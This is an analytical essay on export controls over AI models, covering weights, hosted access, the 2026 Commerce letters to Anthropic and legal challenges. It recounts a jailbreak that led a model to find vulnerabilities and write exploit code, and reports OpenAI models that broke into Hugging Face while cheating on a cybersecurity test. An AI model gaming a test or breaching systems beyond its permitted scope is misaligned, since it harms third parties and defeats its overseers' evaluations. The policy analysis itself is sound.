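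A substitute doesn't have to match frontier models to be useful. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. In July, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The obstacle was safeguards rather than export controls, but a foreign customer who couldn't get a licence could be expected to respond the same way.

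Controls on American open models would have another drawback. According to Just Security, shutting down open-weight work in the United States would mostly move users to Chinese models. The Lawfare article from September compares those models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China supplied to developing countries, and recounts that Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its own network. The parallel is imperfect because a country that has downloaded K3 can keep running it whatever Moonshot does, though it would still depend on Moonshot or a rival for the next version.

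### Where a control can still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints where officials can stop something by acting on a few companies. Licensing copies of a file that anyone can download does not give officials such a chokepoint.

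Hardware is a better candidate. At one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so just holding it in memory requires 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 18 if it is compressed to half a byte per weight. Renting 35 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $50,000 a month. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a criminal group or a government easily could. Chip controls therefore can't stop a hostile government from running K3, but they can limit how many copies it runs at once, which matters for tasks that need thousands of copies working in parallel.

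Running the model is expensive, so many users will go to a company that hosts it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse, and that governments should drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims. A host can watch for attacks and cut off a customer even when the weights are public, but an attacker can then move to a less careful host in another country or to rented machines.

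Officials can also act against the developer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for Chinese AI companies. A listing would require suppliers to get a licence before sending Moonshot American chips or software, so it could delay the company's next model. It would not affect the copies of K3 that people already had. A control on American weights would not prevent the distillation that Kratsios complained about either, because a company needs only a model's answers to distil it.

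Uren thinks an outright US ban on foreign open-weight models would be a mistake. They are cheaper, companies can run them on their own hardware, and they have proved useful for defence. He also expects the run of strong open releases to end soon, partly because of what Beijing may do.

### Export lists outside the United States

The Chinese government could restrict K3's successors before their release, which no American agency can do. Uren describes reports in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including new open-weight models. He suspects the government won't tolerate the free release of models capable of serious hacking, since research from May 2026 showed that users can quickly remove the safeguards from open models. But Z.ai's Zixuan Li made a commercial argument for openness in November 2025, saying that Chinese companies needed to be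 open for people to use their models.

China has legal tools for this. Its catalogue of prohibited and restricted export technologies has covered some AI techniques since 2020, when the government added personalised recommendation algorithms and AI interfaces such as speech recognition. Anything in the restricted part needs an export licence. A catch-all clause in the Export Control Law of 2020 also requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, should know or has heard from the authorities that the export may endanger national security and interests, or may serve terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. "National security and interests" is broad enough to cover almost any strong model, so Beijing could in effect tell Moonshot that it needs a licence, as the US government does to companies with an "is informed" letter.

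European catch-all clauses are narrower. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, a national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item that may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that can carry them, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. A separate clause covers surveillance technology intended for repression or serious human rights violations. The United Kingdom kept similar controls on weapons and military uses when it left the EU. These clauses could apply to closed weights sent to a missile laboratory, whether or not a control list names model weights, but would not normally apply to a sale to a bank.

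Before the United States adopted its 2025 rule, the European Commission was finalising a risk assessment to decide whether AI needed export controls, according to CEPA's *Curbing Code*. EU and British lists draw heavily on the common lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members decide by consensus. Russia is a member, so adding model weights to the common lists would need its agreement. The entry would not bind China, which is not a member.

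Such an entry would also not cover open models, because the Wassenaar lists generally exempt software and technology "in the public domain", which they define in nearly the same words as section 734.7. A government that wanted to use these lists to control the release of open weights would first have to persuade the other members to change an exemption that also protects textbooks and scientific papers.

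## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Someone who uses a closed model over the internet never receives its weights, so a control on weights alone would not affect most users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to go further with a letter that led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models for everyone because, as Rozenshtein explains, the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Whether the EAR allow such a control depends on what, if anything, a provider exports when a person abroad types a question and gets an answer. The export could be the weights, the answer or access to the running model.

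### The weights file

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. A developer that sends weights to São Paulo over the internet has therefore clearly exported them.

Giving the file to a foreigner inside the United States is harder to classify. That is a deemed export only if the developer releases or transfers "technology" or source code, and the definition expressly excludes object code. Programmers write and read source code, while object code is the version a computer executes. A weights file is neither, but it resembles object code because machines use it and people can't read it. If BIS treated weights as object code, a laboratory in California could give them to a Brazilian engineer there without making a deemed export, although sending them to Brazil would still be an export.

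BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by listing weights as technology. The definition of technology, reproduced in *Technology Definitions* from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), covers information necessary for the development, production, use or operation of an item, among other activities. If the model is the item, its weights fit this definition because nobody can operate the model without them. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls.

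### What BIS has told cloud companies

To control ordinary use of a hosted model, the government has to show that access is itself an export. For a foreign user in the United States, access is an export only if it counts as a release. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as a foreign person inspecting something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receiving either in an oral or written exchange. A user of a hosted model sees prompts and answers, but not the weights, architecture or code, so the provider has released nothing unless an answer contains controlled technology. If the user is abroad, the provider still has not sent the model out of the country.

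BIS used similar reasoning in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about how the rules apply to it. The first (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) concerned a company that rented out computing power. BIS found that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. It would be exporting if it sent a customer an unpublished manual or controlled software for using the service.

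Under an exception in the 2009 opinion, Americans need a licence for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, even if they export nothing. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the service will assist such work. An AI company that learned a customer was using its model to design a nerve agent could therefore need a licence to continue the service, whether or not hosted access generally counts as an export.

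The second opinion, from January 2011, is listed in BIS's archived *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". It dealt with foreign network administrators at a cloud company. According to *Once More Unto the Breach* (Burns, 2011), BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data and so made no deemed export to those administrators. Burns, an export lawyer, thought neither opinion had produced a "clear victor".

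The third comes closest to a hosted model. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS considered software that customers use on the provider's servers without downloading it. A foreign user sends data to an American server, which processes it and sends back the result. BIS found no export of software, even when the software was a restricted encryption product and the user was a foreign government. It added, without elaborating, that "there may be export of technology in this context".

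Cloud companies have relied on this position for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website after the Anthropic letter. The government could still try to argue that hosted AI models differ from the services in those opinions. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and the company in that case could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI company's own model processes each prompt and generates each answer. That difference helps the government argue that the answers are exports, but it gives much less support to the claim that the model itself is exported, because BIS's 2014 opinion also dealt with a provider's own software.

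### Potential access and passwords

BIS gave the position a firmer basis in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a rule it adopted after public comment. It explained that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access by definition does not reveal the technology. Three commenters asked BIS to state in the regulation that only actual access counts. BIS declined because it considered the intent clear. The statement about potential access therefore appears only in the rule's explanation, while the binding text relies on the word "reveals".

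In the same rule, BIS confirmed that the EAR do not control services as such, except through the restriction on weapons work and the prohibition on servicing an item involved in a violation of the rules.

The 2016 rule also restricts sharing passwords and decryption keys, because BIS stopped treating the transfer of properly encrypted technology across a border as an export. Anyone who gives out "access information" knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same authorisation as for releasing the technology itself. BIS defines access information as information that allows access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, such as a decryption key or a password. This would include the password to a store of encrypted weights but not a customer's API key for a hosted model, which lets the customer send prompts to the model without decrypting anything.

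### The distillation argument

The government's best argument that hosted access is an export relies on distillation, in which a company trains a rival model on another model's answers. With enough answers, the rival may gain the abilities that made the original worth controlling. The government can then argue that access transfers the technology in substance, even though the weights do not move. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to make a similar argument and notes that Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities this way.

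Harvard Law Review replies that the possibility of distillation should not turn a chat session into a release of the model, by analogy with the object code exclusion. An engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, though the process is difficult and inefficient. BIS knows this and still doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a release of source code or a deemed export.

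The analogy is useful but limited. The exclusion applies only to deemed exports, so it helps a foreign engineer in San Francisco more than a user abroad. Distillation may also be a more practical threat than reverse engineering, which would favour the government. But reverse engineering recovers something close to the original program, while distillation produces an imitation with different weights, so the distiller never receives the original item.

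A small change of wording in 2016 also counts against the government. BIS had proposed that technology could include information "gleaned" through visual inspection. A commenter objected that this made the classification depend on the viewer's ability, which nobody can know or measure, and suggested "revealed" instead. BIS agreed. The distillation argument relies on the kind of test BIS discarded, because whether a model's answers pass on its abilities depends on the recipient's skill, computing power and intentions.

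Even if the argument succeeded, it would justify something narrower than a ban on foreign access, because it applies to a company that sends millions of systematic queries, not to an accountant in Toronto who asks for help with a spreadsheet. A provider can limit bulk querying without checking users' nationality. The BLADE bill of 2026 deals with distillation directly.

Commerce might also cite the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud-based services. But those sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President power over financial transactions and foreign-held property as well as exports. According to Harvard Law Review, it is far from clear that Commerce can use Treasury's reading of that act to broaden the meaning of "release" in the EAR. That act also bars controls on "informational materials",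 a limit that might protect a model's answers.

### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's answer may itself be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for certain activities involving an item, so an answer that explains how to build a controlled item may qualify. Release would then be clear, because the provider sent the answer to the user. BIS's unexplained remark in 2014 about a possible export of technology is compatible with this theory.

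For a particular answer to need a licence, four things have to be true:

- The answer contains information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, or for another activity named in the control list.
- The information is of a kind that the list controls, which usually means that it is "required" for a listed item.
- It is not already published.
- The control applies to the user's country, or to the user's nationality if the user is a foreign person in the United States.

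"Required" narrows the theory considerably, because it covers only technology that is peculiarly responsible for the features that bring an item under control. BIS gives the example of a company that makes a switch for civil aircraft and then modifies it for military ones. The technology common to both switches stays under the lighter civil entry, and only the additional technology for the military version comes under the stricter one. If a model explained both designs to a foreign customer, most of its answer would therefore fall under the civil entry and perhaps a paragraph under the military one.

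Where an entry controls technology for the "use" of an item, information is controlled only if it covers all six of these activities: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Instructions for running a hacking tool cover only operation, so they would not be controlled unless the entry named operation separately.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly covers some answers, since a missile schematic is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a model produced it. It describes Law Reform Institute tests of models from four leading American developers, using several categories from the State Department's arms list. In response to plain questions without jailbreaks, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build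 anything to check that the answers were right. The tests concerned the State Department's rules, which use a different definition from BIS's, so they are better evidence for the general point than for a licence requirement under the EAR.

The exclusion for published information covers an answer that repeats what is on a public website. But even a model that learned largely from public text can combine scattered facts into a working design that nobody has published. The exclusion does not cover that design, because sending it to one customer does not make it available to the public.

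The theory works for particular answers but is harder to defend as a basis for controlling a whole model. Harvard Law Review notes that the June letter named two models, not any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help someone build. The government could argue that all access needs a licence because nobody can predict which answers will be dangerous. Rozenshtein thinks it would have to defend a blanket ban in this way, by showing that the provider's safeguards don't work. But BIS has said that potential access is not a release, and a user has only potential access to an answer that the model has not yet written.

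### Rules written for drawings and known buyers

A hosted model writes a new document for every prompt, often for someone the provider can't identify. When an engineer emails a technical drawing abroad, by contrast, the drawing already exists and the engineer knows who will receive it, so a specialist can classify it once, check the destination and apply for a licence.

Classifying technical information can take an expert hours. If a service answers 100 million prompts a day and one answer in 100,000 raises a serious export question, the provider would have 1,000 answers to review each day. At three hours each, that would require 375 specialists working eight-hour days, and users would wait at least several hours for the answers under review.

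The result also depends on the user's citizenship and location. In Just Security's examples, information may need no licence if it goes to a Canadian citizen in Canada, count as a deemed export if it goes to a South African in the United States, and be banned entirely for a Russian in Russia. Users can hide their location and lie about their citizenship. A provider that blocked every topic on the control lists would make its model useless for much legitimate engineering and research.

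It isn't clear who the exporter is. Just Security argues that it should be the company that develops and runs a closed model, because it decides what safeguards to use and whom to serve. Civil penalties under the EAR do not depend on fault, so the company could still be liable even if a user tricked the model.

The 2009 opinion supports the opposite view. In it, BIS concluded that a cloud provider is ordinarily not the exporter of data its computers produce for a customer, because the customer gets the main benefit. BIS also found that a foreign customer can't be the exporter, since the definition requires a person in the United States. If the same reasoning applied to a chatbot with a foreign user, the export would have no exporter. Just Security's view seems more sensible for a provider whose own model writes the answer, but BIS has not adopted it.

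Just Security recommends concentrating on the most sensitive technologies and not requiring filters to catch everything. It also recommends that officials consider whether foreign models give the same answers. This standard is more realistic than classifying every reply, but a company could not safely rely on it until the agencies put it in writing.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill, would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets the government control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It would cover a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The control would no longer depend on the provider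 revealing anything.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the legislation tracker The Lobby (*Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) publicised a coalition letter asking Congress to include the measure in the annual defence bill. The bill was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

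The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. But the House text also appears to cover software that customers use online, and so access to AI models, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only users connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS recommends extending the Senate version to managed services for training and running models, and suggests that Congress could use the bill to set out what BIS may control when customers use software online.

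| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Any foreign person | Persons and entities connected with four countries |
| Items covered | Anything under ECRA jurisdiction | Items on the control list |
| Services covered | Any network access, apparently including hosted models | Rented computing infrastructure |

The bill's supporters evidently think BIS lacks this power now. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a statement from his office, Senator Dave McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign companies train models on advanced chips remotely. Mayer Brown infers that lawmakers saw a need for additional authority, while the Anthropic letter seems to rely on Commerce already having that authority. This is at most supporting evidence, because a vote by one chamber in 2026 can't settle what Congress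 meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. BIS's own opinions and its 2016 rule are better evidence that it lacks the power.

BIS acted on chips without waiting for the bill. Its November 2026 rule, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), requires a licence for some sales of chips that will serve Chinese customers remotely. This requirement does not depend on treating remote access as an export, because selling a chip abroad is itself an ordinary export.

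### A user in Toronto and an engineer in San Francisco

Suppose the government has decided to control an American company's hosted model. A Canadian in Toronto uses the model, and a Brazilian engineer on a work visa works at the company's San Francisco office.

| What the control covers | User in Toronto | Engineer in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can use the model without a licence | Company may need a licence to give the engineer the file, but not to let the engineer chat with the model |
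| Answers | Company needs a licence only for answers containing technology controlled for Canada | Company needs a licence only for answers containing technology controlled for Brazil |
| Access | Company needs a licence for any use | Company needs a licence for any use |

If the control covers weights, the user in Toronto might not notice it. The company would be exporting the weights if it copied them to a Canadian data centre to speed up the service, but the user could keep using the servers in the United States. The engineer's job could change a lot, unless the control exempted regular employees as 4E091 did.

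If export controls cover a model's answers, the user in Toronto loses little, because many controls don't apply to Canada. An American visiting Toronto would be in much the same position, since sending technology out of the United States is an export whatever the recipient's nationality. For the engineer, the outcome depends on nationality. A colleague born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian, because the rule is based on the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The engineer may also work with internal models that are more capable than the public version and have fewer safeguards. Just Security suggests that companies manage this risk as defence contractors do, with logs, staff screening, training and audits.

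If access itself is an export, the company needs a licence before either person can ask the model any question. The House bill could have the same effect if the Secretary made the required finding. It would cover the engineer too, because a foreign person in San Francisco who connects to a server in Virginia is using the server from another location. The Senate version would affect neither person. Under the EAR as BIS has explained them since 2009, both could use the model without a licence as long as its answers contained no controlled technology.

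## The June 2026 licence letters to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the broadest of these approaches to one company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models. He relaxed the requirement in a second letter on 26 June and withdrew it in a third on 30 June. The public learned the wording of the first two letters from journalists.

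### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that could help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access to Anthropic's models for defending software.

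Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. Much of the later dispute was about whether this bypass had exposed anything dangerous.

A company-side source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Anthropic had told officials about the release several times beforehand and they had not objected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's own testing of Fable had raised no significant concerns. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, but no official has confirmed that. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had made clear that the release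 would be the first test of the 2 June executive order on AI security.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon would not discuss the details, saying only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

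### The letter of 12 June

On Friday afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license", according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered exports, re-exports, transfers within a foreign country and deemed exports, and applied to every destination and every foreign person. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, but gave no technical details of the problem.

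The letter required licences rather than ordering a shutdown, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no licence. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the requirement also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian student in Boston, though not permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, announced that it was disabling both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed online.

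A company that already verified every customer's citizenship could have kept serving its American users. Few consumer services do this, so a nationality rule that takes effect immediately will usually work as a ban on all users.

The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, without the exemption for regular employees that BIS had attached to 4E091.

### The partial permission and the withdrawal

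Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and the two sides talked almost daily. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for a story in Fortune (2026). Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which reportedly reduced friction. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had meanwhile signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

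On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list "at any time".

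Mythos 5, the model with weaker safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the main concern is who gets access, because officials could check a list of 100 organisations but not the general public. But the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, so on a literal reading a Brazilian engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but would still need one for Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards.

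Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick told Brown that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited, and Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other Glasswing partners would get it.

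By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it works in over 99 per cent of cases and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. If one attempt in 100 got through and attempts were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic also relies on monitoring to catch people who keep trying. The new classifier has the drawback of blocking more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

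The company also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access:** Government partners can test new models and their safeguards before broad release, if the models materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.
- **Information sharing:** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify officials, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
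- **Joint research:** It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power.
- **Industry standard:** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic announced these commitments in a public post and described them as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing and partly new proposals. It did not present them as licence terms, so breaking one would not by itself seem to violate the EAR. Anthropic is under pressure to keep them because the Commerce Department can send another letter.

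### What the two sides dispute

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found a bypass, that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down, and that Anthropic had not done so when the letter arrived. They disagree about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic responded.

The administration described the bypass as serious. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon usable, and Fox Business reported that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that Fable had also written code demonstrating an exploit, which its first statement had not mentioned. But it reported that every model it had tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the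 Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's case is better supported on this point because the administration has not made public the evidence for its more serious description.

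The evidence about the company's conduct is weaker on both sides, because most of it comes from unnamed sources. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). In a Politico report relayed by IAPP, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that on the first call it had received no details beyond the demand to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

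These accounts may partly describe different requests. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model but been willing to fix a specific flaw once officials had described it. Officials might reasonably have wanted the model offline while the company investigated. The timing is also disputed. An official told Axios that the conversations began early on Friday and lasted for hours, whereas company-side sources say the call at about 1 p.m. was the first in which officials set out the demand.

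The administration may also have acted because it suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person who said this was part of the reason for the June restrictions. According to the White House, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Semafor wrote that the concern reportedly involved a South Korean telecommunications provider.

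An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak. That could be true even if officials had raised it weeks earlier and were still concerned about it. But if Chinese access was a motive, the company was negotiating over only part of the government's concern, and a better classifier would not have addressed the rest.

Some observers suspected retaliation. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Rozenshtein recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the restrictions, but his approval is not evidence of why Lutnick acted.

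### Two legal bases

Lutnick cited one provision of the EAR and one of ECRA, the statute behind the EAR. The EAR provision, section 744.22(b), lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because they pose an unacceptable risk of involving a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The provision applies to any item subject to the EAR, so BIS does not have to put the item on the control list first. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could be diverted to such users, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

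The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, authorises the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Critics object that a rule about military intelligence in a few countries cannot justify a requirement covering every foreign person. Under that requirement, a hospital in Norway needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence agency. Harvard Law Review calls the choice of provision odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide requirement.

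The government could reply that access is easy to pass on. BIS used the same reasoning to apply the 4E091 requirement worldwide, pointing to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The reported access to Mythos through a foreign partner would be another example.

This reply is somewhat persuasive for resellers, or for large foreign companies with business in China. It is much less persuasive for individual users in allied countries, and least persuasive for Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the company can vet and monitor. The phrase "specific exports" also fits a named buyer or a defined group of buyers better than everyone without American citizenship or permanent residence.

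ECRA may give the government a better argument, because section 4817(b)(1) concerns a type of technology, not a list of destinations. The difficulty is how a technology is identified as emerging. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, they wrote, the statute requires before it can identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

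If that process has to come first, the provision cannot support an order issued within a day of a warning. If it can come later, the department could call almost any new product an emerging technology, control it immediately and justify the control afterwards. The government needs a reading between these two, such as one that allows a short emergency control that lapses unless the department completes the process, but Lutnick's letter had no such time limit.

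Lutnick's letter covered the two models themselves, whereas in 2025 BIS had listed only model weights. As Mayer Brown points out, information counts as technology under the EAR only in connection with some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. Both provisions also apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers, so the order depended on the contested claim that hosted access is an export. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

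### What a letter does quickly

Amazon called on Thursday evening, Lutnick's letter arrived about a day later, and Fable was offline that night. By comparison, companies had four months to prepare for the 2025 rule. If Amazon had found a way to turn Fable into a reliable tool for attacking power grids, four months would have been far too long.

The Commerce Department can also lift a letter's requirements quickly. Lutnick removed the requirements in this letter after 18 days, while 4E091 was still on the control list more than a year after BIS announced that it would not enforce that entry. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that officials had worked diligently "in just two weeks" to protect security while keeping America's lead in AI.

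Lutnick could act so fast because a letter needs to contain very little. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have used the temporary 0Y521 category, where it listed the geospatial imagery software in 2020.

| | Letter of 12 June 2026 | 0Y521 listing | ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Anthropic | Every exporter of the item | Every exporter of the item |
| What it covers | Two models, by name | Items matching a published technical description | Closed weights trained with 10²⁶ operations or more |
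| When it ends | "Until further notice" | After one year, unless BIS renews it | No set date |

Naming the models made the scope easy to understand but tied it to product names. On its face, the requirement would not have covered an equally capable successor sold under a new name. It still applied to Fable 5 after the model was repaired with a new classifier, until Lutnick decided to end it.

The letter also set no threshold for other developers to check their models against. An administration official told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. The official did not say how anyone would measure that level. The members of Congress asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on, what criteria would govern its removal, and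 who would decide. They wanted an answer by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent the partial permission.

A published threshold would have to distinguish minor jailbreaks from serious ones. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. It argues that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases if the government applied that standard across the industry. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but if some jailbreaks are unavoidable, a rule triggered by any jailbreak would eventually cover every model.

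Anthropic is drafting an alternative with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first, since weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on the last two, because it amounted to asking the model to find and fix flaws in code.

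The draft does not specify how to combine the four scores, so officials could agree with Anthropic on every score and still disagree about whether to recall the model.

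## How a developer can challenge a control

A developer that disagrees with a control can ask BIS to classify its model, apply for a licence, appeal within the Commerce Department or go to court. Anthropic relied on negotiation in June 2026 and got its models back without a formal ruling. A smaller company might not get the almost daily meetings with officials that Anthropic had, so it would depend much more on the written procedures.

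### Classification requests and advisory opinions

The simplest step is a classification request. The developer describes its product, and BIS replies with the ECCN that covers it, if any. BIS's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* gives the agency 14 calendar days to answer. A developer with a broader question, such as whether a new service involves any export, can ask for an advisory opinion, which BIS must give within 30 days.

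Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, made such a request in June 1997 because he wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. About three weeks later, officials told him that four of his five programs were on the control list, but that he could freely export the first chapter of his printed textbook. He disagreed, but now had a specific decision to challenge in court.

A classification has limited legal weight. BIS warns that nobody may cite one as evidence that the government has determined an item to be subject to the EAR, presumably because another agency might claim jurisdiction over it.

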